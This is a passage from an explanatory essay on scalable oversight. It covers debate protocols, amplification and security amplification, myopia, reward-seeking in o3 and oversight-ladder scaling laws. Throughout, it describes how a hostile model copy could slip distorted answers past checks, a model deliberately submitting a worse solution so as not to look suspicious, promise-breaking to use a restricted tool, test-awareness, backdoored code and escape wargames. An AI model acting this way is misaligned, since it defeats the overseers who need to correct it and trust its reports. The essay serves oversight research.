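The last column matters for a tree with three levels, as the protocol makes clear:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into q subquestions and answers each of them. Her subanswers must combine to the answer she gave, or she loses.
2. Bob works out the weights. If their total exceeds an agreed limit on ρ, Alice loses for making an argument that is too delicate.
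3. Otherwise Bob picks one subquestion at random, choosing i with probability t_i / Σ t_j. The debate moves down to that subquestion, and Alice now defends the answer she gave to it.
4. After d levels, a person judges the leaf. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

### Why a wrong answer gets caught

Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, and let B be the set of subquestions she also answered wrongly. Her subanswers combine to her wrong answer, and the correct subanswers would combine to the correct answer. Flipping exactly the subanswers in B turns one set into the other, so B is a sensitive block and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a subquestion from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

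If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, one level further down, and the same reasoning applies. The probability that she is still defending a wrong answer at the leaf, where the person will contradict her, is at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d).

This is the lowest the probability can be, whatever Alice does. If she breaks one of the rules on the way, she loses sooner.

With three levels, 99 subquestions per question and a limit of 4 on ρ, each run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64. The chance of missing it in n runs is at most (63/64)^n, which falls below 1 per cent at n = 293. Each run needs one human judgement, so the person judges at most 293 of the 99³ = 970,299 leaves. Alice gives 297 subanswers per run, or about 87,000 in total, which is also far fewer than the whole tree requires.

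The saving is possible because a false conclusion requires many false leaves. If Alice claims 66 supporting items at every node and her conclusion is false, then 17 of the top items must be false, along with 17 items under each of those and 17 leaves under each of those in turn. That makes 4,913 false leaves, or about 1.7 per cent of the leaves that Bob might reach.

If every level is a conjunction of 99 parts, ρ is 99 and random checking no longer saves work. A single false leaf is enough to make the whole claim false, and each run has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The person would need about 4.5 million runs to reach 99 per cent confidence, so reading every leaf once would be less work.

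Random checking also becomes less practical as the tree gets deeper. With ρ at 4, a five-level tree needs about 4,700 runs, and a ten-level tree needs about 4.8 million. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^20 leaves in the full ten-level tree, but it is still far too many judgements for a person to make about one question.

Bob only has to understand how Alice's answers fit together, not which of them are wrong. If the aggregator is simple, an ordinary program could do his job. This removes an assumption that prover-estimator debate relied on. When a reader asked about flaws that Alice can see and Bob can't, Irving answered that the earlier approach depends on Bob knowing what Alice knows, and that it would fail if she were a much stronger or very different model. In the new protocol, Alice gains nothing from being more capable than Bob, but an honest Alice must still be capable enough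 to know the answer to every subquestion that comes up and to find a decomposition within the limit.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that for a given tree, the number of human judgements can't fall much below ρ^d. This holds even when Bob is honest and works with the judge, both can see the whole tree, and they can question Alice as much as they like. Their only limit is that they can ask the oracle at most m questions.

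Consider how the checker divides its questions among the leaves. At any node with sensitivity ρ, some sensitive block receives at most a fraction 1/ρ of the attention. If every block received more, the checker's own pattern of attention, slightly scaled, would give a set of weights with a total below ρ, which the definition rules out. Within that neglected block, each subquestion again has a neglected block of its own. After d levels, there is a set of leaves that receives at most ρ^(−d) of the attention and can still reverse the conclusion. The checker can tell the true case from the false one only by asking about one of those leaves, and m questions achieve this with probability at most mρ^(−d). To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, it needs

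m ≥ (1 − 2ε) ρ^d.

For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a 1 per cent error rate, the minimum is 63 questions. The protocol uses 293, which is less than five times as many.

The proof assumes that different leaves contain different questions, and that the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking. Interactive proofs often do far better by exploiting the internal structure of a computation, but applying those methods here would require something like reading the code that produces a person's judgements, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a milder relaxation would help, or whether Bob could use his own ability to solve the problems instead of only sampling them.

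### Checking one model without an opponent

Debate needs a second model with the right incentives. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubted that developers could count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. They returned to an older design in which one untrusted prover has to convince a verifier. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that this design can't work efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle, because the result may depend on every oracle answer being right. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for conditions under which it does work.

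Checking a random part of a decomposition can be enough when the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human oracle's answers change. The model records every question it would have asked a person, along with its predicted answers, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which stops the model from altering any entry later. The model then proves cryptographically that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random for a person to check.

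The number of checks is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the record. If a result rests on 10,000 judgements and would survive errors in 2 per cent of them, it can be false only if more than 200 judgements are wrong. A random sample of 228 then has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one wrong judgement. A model that could break the cryptography could cheat, so the paper also gives slower versions that remain secure against a prover with unlimited computing power.

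The other result does not require robustness, but it does require the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a single query to the oracle at a random point will almost certainly expose a false set of answers. A fixed database can be written as such a polynomial, but human judgement is not known to have any such structure.

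Robustness is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight. Li and colleagues show that ε-robustness keeps ρ within about 1/ε. Unequal weights can make the search more efficient. If Alice counts 66 of 99 papers as support for a false claim, a random pick from all 99 has a 17 per cent chance of finding one she wrongly counted, and a random pick from her 66 has a 26 per cent chance. The single-prover method also needs the whole computation laid out from the start. In a debate, Alice can work out the next subquestions as she goes, which suits a task like comparing transit plans much better.

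### Which arguments are robust

A conclusion has low sensitivity when it rests, with some margin, on many overlapping pieces of evidence. The prover-estimator paper suggests empirical science and legal argument as examples. A cost comparison can also have low sensitivity. If one transit design is 30 per cent cheaper and its budget has a hundred items of similar size, no small group of mistakes can reverse the ranking. If a tunnel accounts for half the cost, Bob's weights will lead him to check the tunnel more often than the bus shelters.

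A mathematical proof has high sensitivity, since one false lemma invalidates it. The paper suggests that debaters supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for less exact ones. This would cover many highly sensitive arguments, but only those that somebody can state formally.

Many claims that matter for safety are conjunctions about the real world. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases, which legislators did not notice when they passed the laws. "This bill contains no harmful clause" depends on every clause, just as "this network has no exploitable weakness" depends on every machine. The opposite claims are easy to check. To show that a bill contains a harmful clause, Alice only has to point to it, and ρ is 1. The claims an overseer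 would most like to confirm before deploying a system are usually conjunctions, which are harder to check.

Chen and colleagues propose making a computation more robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects the result against careless answers, but it doesn't make a false part easier to find. Suppose a proof has 99 lemmas, one of them false, and three experts give an opinion on each. A dishonest model has to misreport only two of the 297 opinions, so checking one at random finds a lie with probability 2/297. With one opinion per lemma, the probability would be 1/99, which is higher. The conclusion would become less sensitive to a single false lemma only if a different argument made it no longer depend on every lemma.

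The calculation also doesn't detect when pieces of evidence depend on each other, like the ten safety studies that shared one theory. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. Rewriting an argument mathematically can also make it formally stable, but Irving pointed out that this tends to produce subclaims that no model can answer. This is why the theorems require Alice to be able to answer all of them.

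### When the person at the leaf is wrong

All these protocols treat the person's judgement as the definition of the right answer. If people sometimes make mistakes, the 293 runs that catch a dishonest Alice can also defeat an honest one, because a single contradiction is enough. If the person misjudges 1 leaf in 100 at random, an honest Alice survives all 293 runs only about 5 per cent of the time. Having three people judge each leaf independently and taking the majority raises this to about 92 per cent, but takes three times the work.

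*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops the assumption that people check correctly. In its model, one person questions one language model, for example about whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. Each check that the answer passes adds evidence for the claim, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold. The paper bounds the chance that the person accepts a false claim, whatever the model does, given limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly.

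The paper also shows that extra checks have drawbacks. Each one gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected and leaves a tired reviewer with less effort for each check. Splitting a review into small checks therefore helps only if it makes each check easier to do reliably by enough to offset these drawbacks. In one calculation about multiplying matrices, five small randomised checks met the accuracy targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort did not. That calculation used assumed figures for human effort, and the paper's experiments used only language models, so the error rates of human reviewers remain to be measured.

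Repeating judgements doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share, and Alice can learn to choose subclaims that lead judges into those mistakes. Irving accepted this when a reader raised it. He described debate and amplification as ways of speeding up a much larger evaluation, in which people would judge every branch. If human bias would make the full evaluation wrong, the faster version will be wrong too. He was particularly concerned about plans to use these methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

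## Components that work against the overseer

The protocols for checking a random part of an argument work no matter how Alice lies, but they assume that nothing she writes can change how the person at the leaf judges. Ordinary amplification assumes more, because it has no opponent to challenge an answer, so H relies on the copies of X trying to answer the question.

One copy came out of training preferring AI control over city systems. H asks it how much the signalling equipment in one transit design will cost to maintain over 30 years. To push H towards the automated design, the copy needs an aim other than answering the question, some idea of what the answer is for, and a wrong answer that passes H's checks. That answer must also still have its effect after H combines it with the others.

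Splitting the task does little to change a model's aim of working against the overseer, because every copy of the model has the preferences that training put into its weights, whatever H asks it.

Decomposition keeps the copy from seeing which design is ahead, whether maintenance costs will decide the matter, or whether anybody is testing it. The copy could still follow a fixed rule, such as favouring automated equipment in every answer, but this would distort many answers that don't matter and give an auditor more to find. If 1 per cent of leaf answers are distorted in a way that a person can recognise, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the copy can pick out the one answer in 10,000 that matters and distort only that, the same checks have a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

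Small questions make a wrong answer easier to get past a check, because a helper who checks an answer, such as a maintenance figure, sees as little of the task as the copy that produced it. Reasonable estimates cover a range, and nobody can call a figure near the bottom of that range a mistake. Models already sometimes consider how an answer will look to a checker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a test. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

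Whether the effect survives depends partly on how much a few false leaf answers change the combined answer. Copies that answer separate questions can't communicate unless H passes messages between them, but they may not need to, because they have the same weights. If each copy skews its own figure in favour of automation, the effects add up.

### When honest copies can outvote a hostile one

Reliability amplification assumes that agents turn hostile rarely and independently of each other. Christiano used himself as an example, supposing that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies would be very unlikely to include two with that urge on the same day.

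The scheme also requires that no member of the group be much more capable than the rest. If each of three agents has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, about 3 per cent of groups contain at least one hostile agent. If a hostile agent is clever enough to win every discussion, the group would fail about three times as often as a single agent. Christiano thought that probably no scheme could protect a group of friendly humans with a small chance of including a malicious superintelligence.

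A malicious agent that is smarter than the honest agents can do harm even if they always reject its proposals. It can vote for whichever of their two proposals has a flaw too subtle for them to anticipate. If it is no smarter than they are, they can offset its vote by favouring the better proposal themselves.

It is hard to find voters that have equal abilities and would also turn hostile only independently of each other. Copies of one model have equal abilities, but they are unlikely to turn hostile independently, because if training gave X a hostile aim, all three voters have it. H could instead have older, trusted models vote alongside the new one. This makes a shared aim less likely, but the new model is then probably the most capable voter.

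Equal ability may not be enough either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) describes an attack on the Go program KataGo. Researchers trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version. A weaker system can therefore defeat a stronger one if it has learned the stronger one's weaknesses. A copy that answers a single question gets no such practice while it works, but it may have had a great deal during training.

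### Security amplification

Some inputs, which Christiano called attacks, might turn any copy that reads them against the overseer. If a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will also persuade ten copies, so having them vote doesn't help.

In October 2016, Paul Christiano proposed security amplification as a separate goal, which means using one policy to build another for which bad inputs are harder to find. He preferred this to counting bad inputs, because even a very rare one matters if somebody can search for it. If the search is exponentially hard, nobody will find one in practice.

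A model would first learn to imitate a person, inheriting that person's weaknesses. Security amplification would make those weaknesses harder to exploit, a new model would learn from the result, and the cycle would repeat. The models would not need to become more capable along the way.

Christiano stated that security amplification removes only weaknesses that came from the person, so any that the learning process adds remain. He also stated that it does not protect an overseer from the model being trained, because the distillation step already depends on the overseer understanding what that model does. Security amplification is therefore meant for copies that turn hostile because of something they read, and it would not help with the copy that came out of training preferring automated signalling.

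His proposed method was meta-execution, in which no copy has to look at the whole input. Its basic unit is a message, made of text and pointers to other messages or to other copies. H might receive the message "Which of [A] and [B] would serve [C] better?", where A and B are pointers to two transit plans and C is a pointer to a description of the city. H can then do one of four things:

- follow a pointer and read what it leads to
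- create a new copy
- send a copy a message, such as "What would [A] cost over 30 years?", and read its reply
- write an answer to the original message and stop.

H can ask about plan A without opening it. The copy that receives the question can pass on pointers to chapters, and the next copies can pass on pointers to paragraphs. Each message carries part of a fixed budget of operations, so the work can't go on forever. Nobody can alter a message once it exists, so a copy only has to give a good reply and doesn't need to know how others are using the same material.

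### A magic phrase and a compelling argument

Christiano imagined an agent that fails badly whenever it sees or thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this flaw, so the agent can't watch out for it.

Under meta-execution, one copy could receive a sentence as a list of pointers to words, each held by a different copy that has seen only that word. By questioning those copies, it could work out that the sentence says some person lacks some property, without reading the sentence. The copies could also vary their wording at random, making it hard for an outsider to control exactly what they write to each other. An attacker could then no longer simply write the trigger phrase, and would have to create a situation in which the copies were likely to produce it themselves. Voting could deal with rare chance appearances of the phrase. None of this works if the trigger is as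 common as "one more", and Christiano considered an agent that fragile too insecure to start from.

An unreasonably compelling argument, one that convinces people of something it gives them no good reason to believe, is harder to handle. Breaking it into words doesn't help, because somebody eventually has to judge whether it is sound. Christiano suggested judging it more abstractly. One copy would decide how to assess whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], without itself seeing all three, and another would review a record of how the judgement was reached. The evaluation would be faulty if the reviewer, knowing exactly how the argument had persuaded its reader, thought it should not have.

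But an argument might pass every such review, convincing the reader, then convincing a reviewer that the reader was right to be convinced, and so on at every level. Security amplification could then never make an attack harder to find than that argument. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure such an argument should be called unreasonable. Barnes's team later found obfuscated arguments that can also survive inspection, which makes both points less reassuring.

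He was most uncertain whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the copies aligned. In a later note he wrote that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. People then largely stopped discussing the idea. A reader who searched an alignment forum some years later found one passing reference to either term in the previous three years.

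### How much one overseer may read

A related argument for security relies on limiting the size of what each person reads. If the simplest attack on a person is more complicated than the simplest questions a group needs, the group can break every input into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

To make this precise, Christiano imagined a well-meaning person who comes up with questions at random, using many different strategies. If µ(Q) is the probability that this person produces question Q, the complexity of Q is

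k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so the less likely a question is, the more complex it counts as. One of the strategies, used half the time, is to think of a random question and then pick one of its subquestions. "When did [a] happen?" could come up while somebody was investigating whether [a] helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If each question has N subquestions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to subquestion Q′, then

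µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

A subquestion is simpler than the question it came from if that question makes up less than 1/(2N) of the total, where N is the number of subquestions per question. With 16 subquestions, the fraction is 1/32, so a subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its source. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one. But the condition is also useful because a hostile copy that can't guess where its question came from has little idea what its answer is for.

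He felt fairly safe assuming that a set of about 10⁸ possible inputs would contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know at what size between the two attacks would begin to appear. He based the lower figure on how many inputs people could test. One person writing a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million. He thought they would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often by deliberately looking for dangerous questions as by random sampling, which makes a test equivalent to 100 million random questions feasible.

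These sets are very small. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an online essay about Christiano's approach, calculates that the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds roughly to phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or to between 6 and 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image. The essay calls a person restricted to inputs this small a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can read as much as fits into a period of between 15 minutes and a day.

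| | High bandwidth | Low bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| If one copy turns hostile | It can pass the attack to others in its messages | Its messages should be too small to carry an attack |
| Knowledge people can't put into words | Available when a person sees enough of the task | Mostly lost |
| Hard philosophical questions | A person can use judgement when they come up | People must work out a method in advance |
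| Ease of trying it | Some version is possible with existing methods | People must first learn to split tasks into tiny pieces |

The essay raises a strong objection to low bandwidth. If there are only 10⁸ possible inputs, somebody could write down the person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. At 200,000 responses a year, this would take 500 years of one person's work, which a large organisation could manage. Anybody who doubts that a lookup table, consulted enough times, could plan a transit system should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

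Christiano accepted this consequence. He hoped that a fairly small set of simple questions would be a sufficient core for all other reasoning. The group would lose particular skills. For example, if it were asked to translate a French sentence that no copy may read in full, it might only be able to recommend a dictionary. It would then have to learn when it could safely rely on outside sources, such as human translators. He thought that if amplification works well at all, it is about equally likely to use an explicit core that people understand or a messy one learned from people.

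Christiano had some evidence from a game in which two debaters argue about what is in a picture. One might claim that it shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears, then support this with claims about the lines that form an ear. The claims get narrower until the dispute is about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed the honest side could win quite easily. But most people can explain what makes a cat look like a cat, while the dermatologist couldn't explain what makes a mole look dangerous.

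The essay warns against assuming that one system can have the advantages of both the low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth versions. Amplification seems plausible partly because we imagine a sensible person reading a problem and dividing it up, but Christiano's case for security rested mainly on an overseer who never sees the problem. A current model that reads a whole novel at once is a high-bandwidth component, so his argument about small inputs gives no reason to think it is secure.

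### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

The whole system might work against the overseer even if none of the copies did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in a March 2018 critique, to which Christiano added replies.

Yudkowsky called the amplification tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle asked whether anything in the room understands Chinese, but Yudkowsky was interested in the person's lack of influence. If kind and honest people operate a huge program by moving slips of paper, their kindness has no effect on what the program does, because none of them knows what it is doing.

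Yudkowsky's test case was whether helpers who know arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Each helper can learn some algebra in a day, but then stops and remembers nothing. Yudkowsky could see them inventing the method only by running a program none of them understood, and they would then be unable to tell whether the method was serving good or bad ends.

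Christiano replied that he had never assumed that a system of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could carry out an unaligned search, and that he would then have to start over.

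He had described such a case himself. An overseer asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks what action would be best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the second one starts a search for whatever scores highest on an imperfect description, and the result may be something the user would hate. To avoid this, the overseer has to know which combinations of harmless steps are dangerous, which takes more than good sense. A group can also select for ideas that spread well among its members, much as Wentworth feared would happen with messages that travel up a bureaucracy. In both cases the system can work against H even though every copy is sincere.

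Christiano thought that the remaining disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided, and that experiments should settle it. Ought's relay and film-review experiments were too small to settle it.

Yudkowsky's other objection concerns hostile components. You can check that a program solves a Rubik's cube by running it, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out radio signals. He called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. He was interested in Christiano's approach because exact imitation would avoid it. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person adds nothing that the person would not have added.

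The protection may disappear quickly when the imitation is imperfect. Yudkowsky would have trusted a model that behaved exactly like a slightly less clever Christiano, but not one that people just couldn't tell apart from Christiano, because it could do anything that people can't detect. He also argued that imitating someone closely takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that can fool a scholar of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku into thinking he played its moves than one that can beat him. The imitator might therefore have to be dangerously capable before anybody had made it safe.

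To show how little deception might be needed, he supposed that a tree passes a quadrillion messages and that corrupting a billion of them, or one in a million, is enough to control the result. A model that imitates the people in the tree would only have to shift a millionth of its probability towards corrupt messages. Each comparison with a real person's message would then change the odds that the model is dishonest by about one part in a million. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million comparisons, and since a person would have to think for a day to produce each message, that would require more than 19,000 years of work.

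Christiano thought that better mathematics could probably reduce this to a fixed, manageable number of comparisons for each bad model. He agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic and said he wasn't relying on it. His approach needed an overseer smarter than the model, with enough insight into the model's workings to notice harmful side effects, and it needed a way to find the situations in which the model would behave badly. If somebody convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that the approach was doomed.

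### Where a hostile aim could come from

The distillation method affects how likely X is to acquire a hostile aim. Hubinger compares training X to imitate Amplify(X) with training X to win its approval. With perfect training, imitation leads to HCH, a tree made entirely of people, while approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, each trained to win the approval of the person who consults it. Any argument that the second tree is safe has to cover the models as well as the people.

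Approval training also directly rewards X for fooling H. Hubinger thinks this could make X more inclined to deceive, to hide facts during inspections and to make its internal workings harder to read. Approval training does have an advantage, because people can often recognise a good idea they would never have had. Developers could recover HCH by defining approval as closeness to the answer H would have given before seeing X's, but then X would get no credit for having a better idea than H.

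FAR.AI's researchers reached a similar view by rating how able and how motivated a model would be to exploit the models that help oversee it. They rated debate and recursive reward modelling medium for ability, high for incentive and high for overall risk. They rated imitative amplification high for ability, low for incentive and medium for overall risk. Its copies have detailed information about their own weaknesses, but they have an incentive to avoid asking each other questions that would trigger them. If one part of the tree did become hostile, its answer could still "infect" the rest. The researchers described the ratings as subjective and did not measure any of them.

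Training X to imitate H doesn't rule out a hostile aim, because it checks only X's answers and not its reasons for giving them. A model with a different aim would imitate H as well as it could if it predicted that a poor match would lead to retraining. Hubinger suggests that the overseer look for myopia, a simpler property that rules this out. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores what happens afterwards, so it would have no reason to influence the transit plan.

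The overseer can inspect X for myopia periodically or train X to pass the inspection. With periodic inspections, the overseer has to find a problem before X learns to hide it. Training X to pass pushes it away from deception from the start, but X may learn to pass without becoming myopic. H with copies of an earlier X is always at least as strong as the models that X learned to imitate. But the new X may be stronger than those models if it has found a more efficient way to do what they do. Hiding a deceptive aim may also be easier than finding one.

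### Models that side with their grader

The most direct recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They examined whether a version's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader (the process that scores its answers) would reward.

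The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks that described the grader's preference. They didn't put this preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and found that it couldn't finish its task without it.

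| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any invented documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it expected to be rewarded for it.

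The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as which of two ways to write a loop. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to follow the grader over users or company leadership rose on average during training, though the trend varied in strength between sets. When the documents set other authorities against each other, without a grader, the results changed comparatively little. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), argues that the tendency may be hard to train away, because a model that seeks approval and a model that pursues its developers' goals can behave identically while being graded.

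In amplification by approval, Amplify(X) is the grader, so this is evidence that training can give a component an aim other than answering the question, but it doesn't show that the aim is hostile. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect something else, such as its chance of avoiding modification, but their method can't be used to tell the two apart. The first kind, which optimisation pressure alone can produce, will give H a convincing wrong answer if that scores better, but it has no stake in which transit design is chosen. Only the second kind has a reason to care how the rest of the tree uses its answer.

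Testing is also becoming harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, there was evidence that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The share was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so the figures don't show whether the model would have behaved worse outside a test.

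Small questions make it easier for an overseer to test a copy without the copy noticing. An audit that simulates a whole company contains many details that could reveal it is a test, while a question about maintaining signalling equipment can look the same in a test as in a real transit plan. If testers draw their questions from real decomposition trees, a copy that wants to mislead H only when it is safe has little evidence for telling tests from real work. The testers still need questions whose right answers they know, and they lose the advantage whenever a question's wording reveals what the answer is for.

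## How large a gap between overseer and model the schemes can bridge

In each round of amplification, the human H and copies of the current model X only have to supervise the next model, which is slightly better.

Reliability amplification required the voters to have roughly equal abilities, but Christiano did not say how much inequality it could tolerate. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by testing how often a weaker language model stops a stronger one that is trying to evade its oversight. They then calculated how many steps to use in a chain where each model oversees a stronger one.

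### Rating overseers and adversaries

They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a number. If the overseer has a rating of O and the adversary a rating of A, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player who is 100 points ahead wins 64 per cent of games, and one who is 400 points ahead wins 91 per cent, or ten games for every loss.

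Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. It also had two ratings in each oversight game, one as an overseer and one as an adversary. Engels and colleagues expected the game ratings to stay flat while a model was too weak to play, then rise linearly with the general rating, and level off once the model played as well as the game allows. They found all three phases in a counting game where two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last one wins.

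They then fitted such lines to four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column gives the estimated chance that the overseer succeeds with the best number of rungs when the adversary's general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | The adversary's task | The overseer's task | Who gains more from a higher general rating | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer over three rounds | Judge which answer is right without seeing the source text | Overseer | 51.7% |
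| Mafia | Eliminate villagers without being found out | Identify the one hidden Mafia member among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Change a program so that it passes the tests but fails on one chosen input | Say whether the program contains a backdoor | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Play an AI that tries to gain trust and escape from its company | Play the monitor that tries to contain it | Overseer | 9.4% |

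Debate looks much safer than the other games mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. At this gap, the judge does less than two percentage points better than chance. In the other three games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, and the estimated success rate falls almost to zero by a gap of about 1,000 points.

More capable models were not better adversaries in every game. In debate, they were no better at persuading the judge, though they were better at finding the right answer when they were the judge. In the coding game, they wrote working backdoors more often, but the overseer was just as likely to notice these as working backdoors written by weaker models.

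### One rung or two

Suppose the general ratings of the first overseer and the final model differ by g points, and the ladder divides this gap into n equal rungs. Suppose also that overseers have a head start of b points, meaning that an overseer's game rating is b points above that of an equally intelligent adversary. If one extra point of general rating adds one point to both game ratings, the adversary is g/n − b points ahead in each contest. A single defeat ruins the ladder, so the chance of success is

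p(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − b)/400))]^n.

With a gap of 400 points and a head start of 400, an overseer using a single rung wins 50 per cent of the time. With two rungs, each new model is 200 points above its overseer, so the head start puts the overseer 200 points ahead in the game. The overseer wins each contest 76 per cent of the time and both contests 58 per cent of the time, so the second rung is worth adding.

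Without a head start, splitting the gap into smaller steps does not improve the overseer's chances. The overseer wins 9 per cent of single contests across a 400-point gap. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, it wins each contest 24 per cent of the time, but wins both only 6 per cent of the time.

| Gap | Overseer's head start | One rung | Two rungs | Three rungs | Four rungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
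| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 800 | 400 | 9% | 25% | 32% | 33% |

Extra rungs make each contest easier but add another contest to win. If the head start is large, the overseer loses each contest with a small probability of about 10^((g/n − b)/400), and loses somewhere on the ladder with about n times that probability. This total is smallest when

n = g × ln(10) / 400,

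or about one rung for every 174 points. If overseers have no head start, shortening the rungs brings each contest closer to a coin toss but never makes it safer than that, so one rung is best.

In the model, a six-rung ladder needs a head start of about 1,280 points to bridge a 1,000-point gap with a 99 per cent chance of success. This means the overseer would have to beat an equally intelligent adversary about 1,600 times for every loss. Even then, a developer who repeated the whole process 69 times would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one failure.

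In the fitted games, the best number of rungs depended on whether general intelligence helped overseers or adversaries more. In Mafia, debate and wargames, it helped overseers more, and the best number rose with the gap. With backdoored code, two rungs were best over a limited range and one rung was best above it, because general intelligence helped adversaries more.

### What the success rates depend on

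The most important assumption is that the overseen model is trying to win. The prompts told the adversaries to deceive or escape, so an oversight success rate of 10 per cent applies to a determined opponent, and not necessarily to an ordinary model. Even in debate, one of the two strong models must defend a falsehood while the other argues for the truth. Prompted deception may also differ from deception learned in training.

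The rates at 400 points are also extrapolations, because the general ratings of the tested models spanned only 274 points, from 1103 for Llama-3.2-3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond this range and assumed that neither overseers nor adversaries would plateau. The estimates would be too pessimistic if adversaries plateaued early and too optimistic if overseers did.

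The results for ladders were calculated from measurements of single contests, treating the rungs as independent. On a real ladder, each overseer helps to train the next, so a weakness in one could pass to those above it. The calculation also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once its own overseer has won. But catching a backdoor does not remove whatever led the model to write it. The developers still have to train a better model without teaching it to hide backdoors more carefully.

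The experiments ran in early 2025, and current models are far more capable. In AISI's more recent sandbox tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 got past a monitor much more often than earlier models did. That makes it risky to infer from the debate and backdoor results that adversaries gain little from being smarter.

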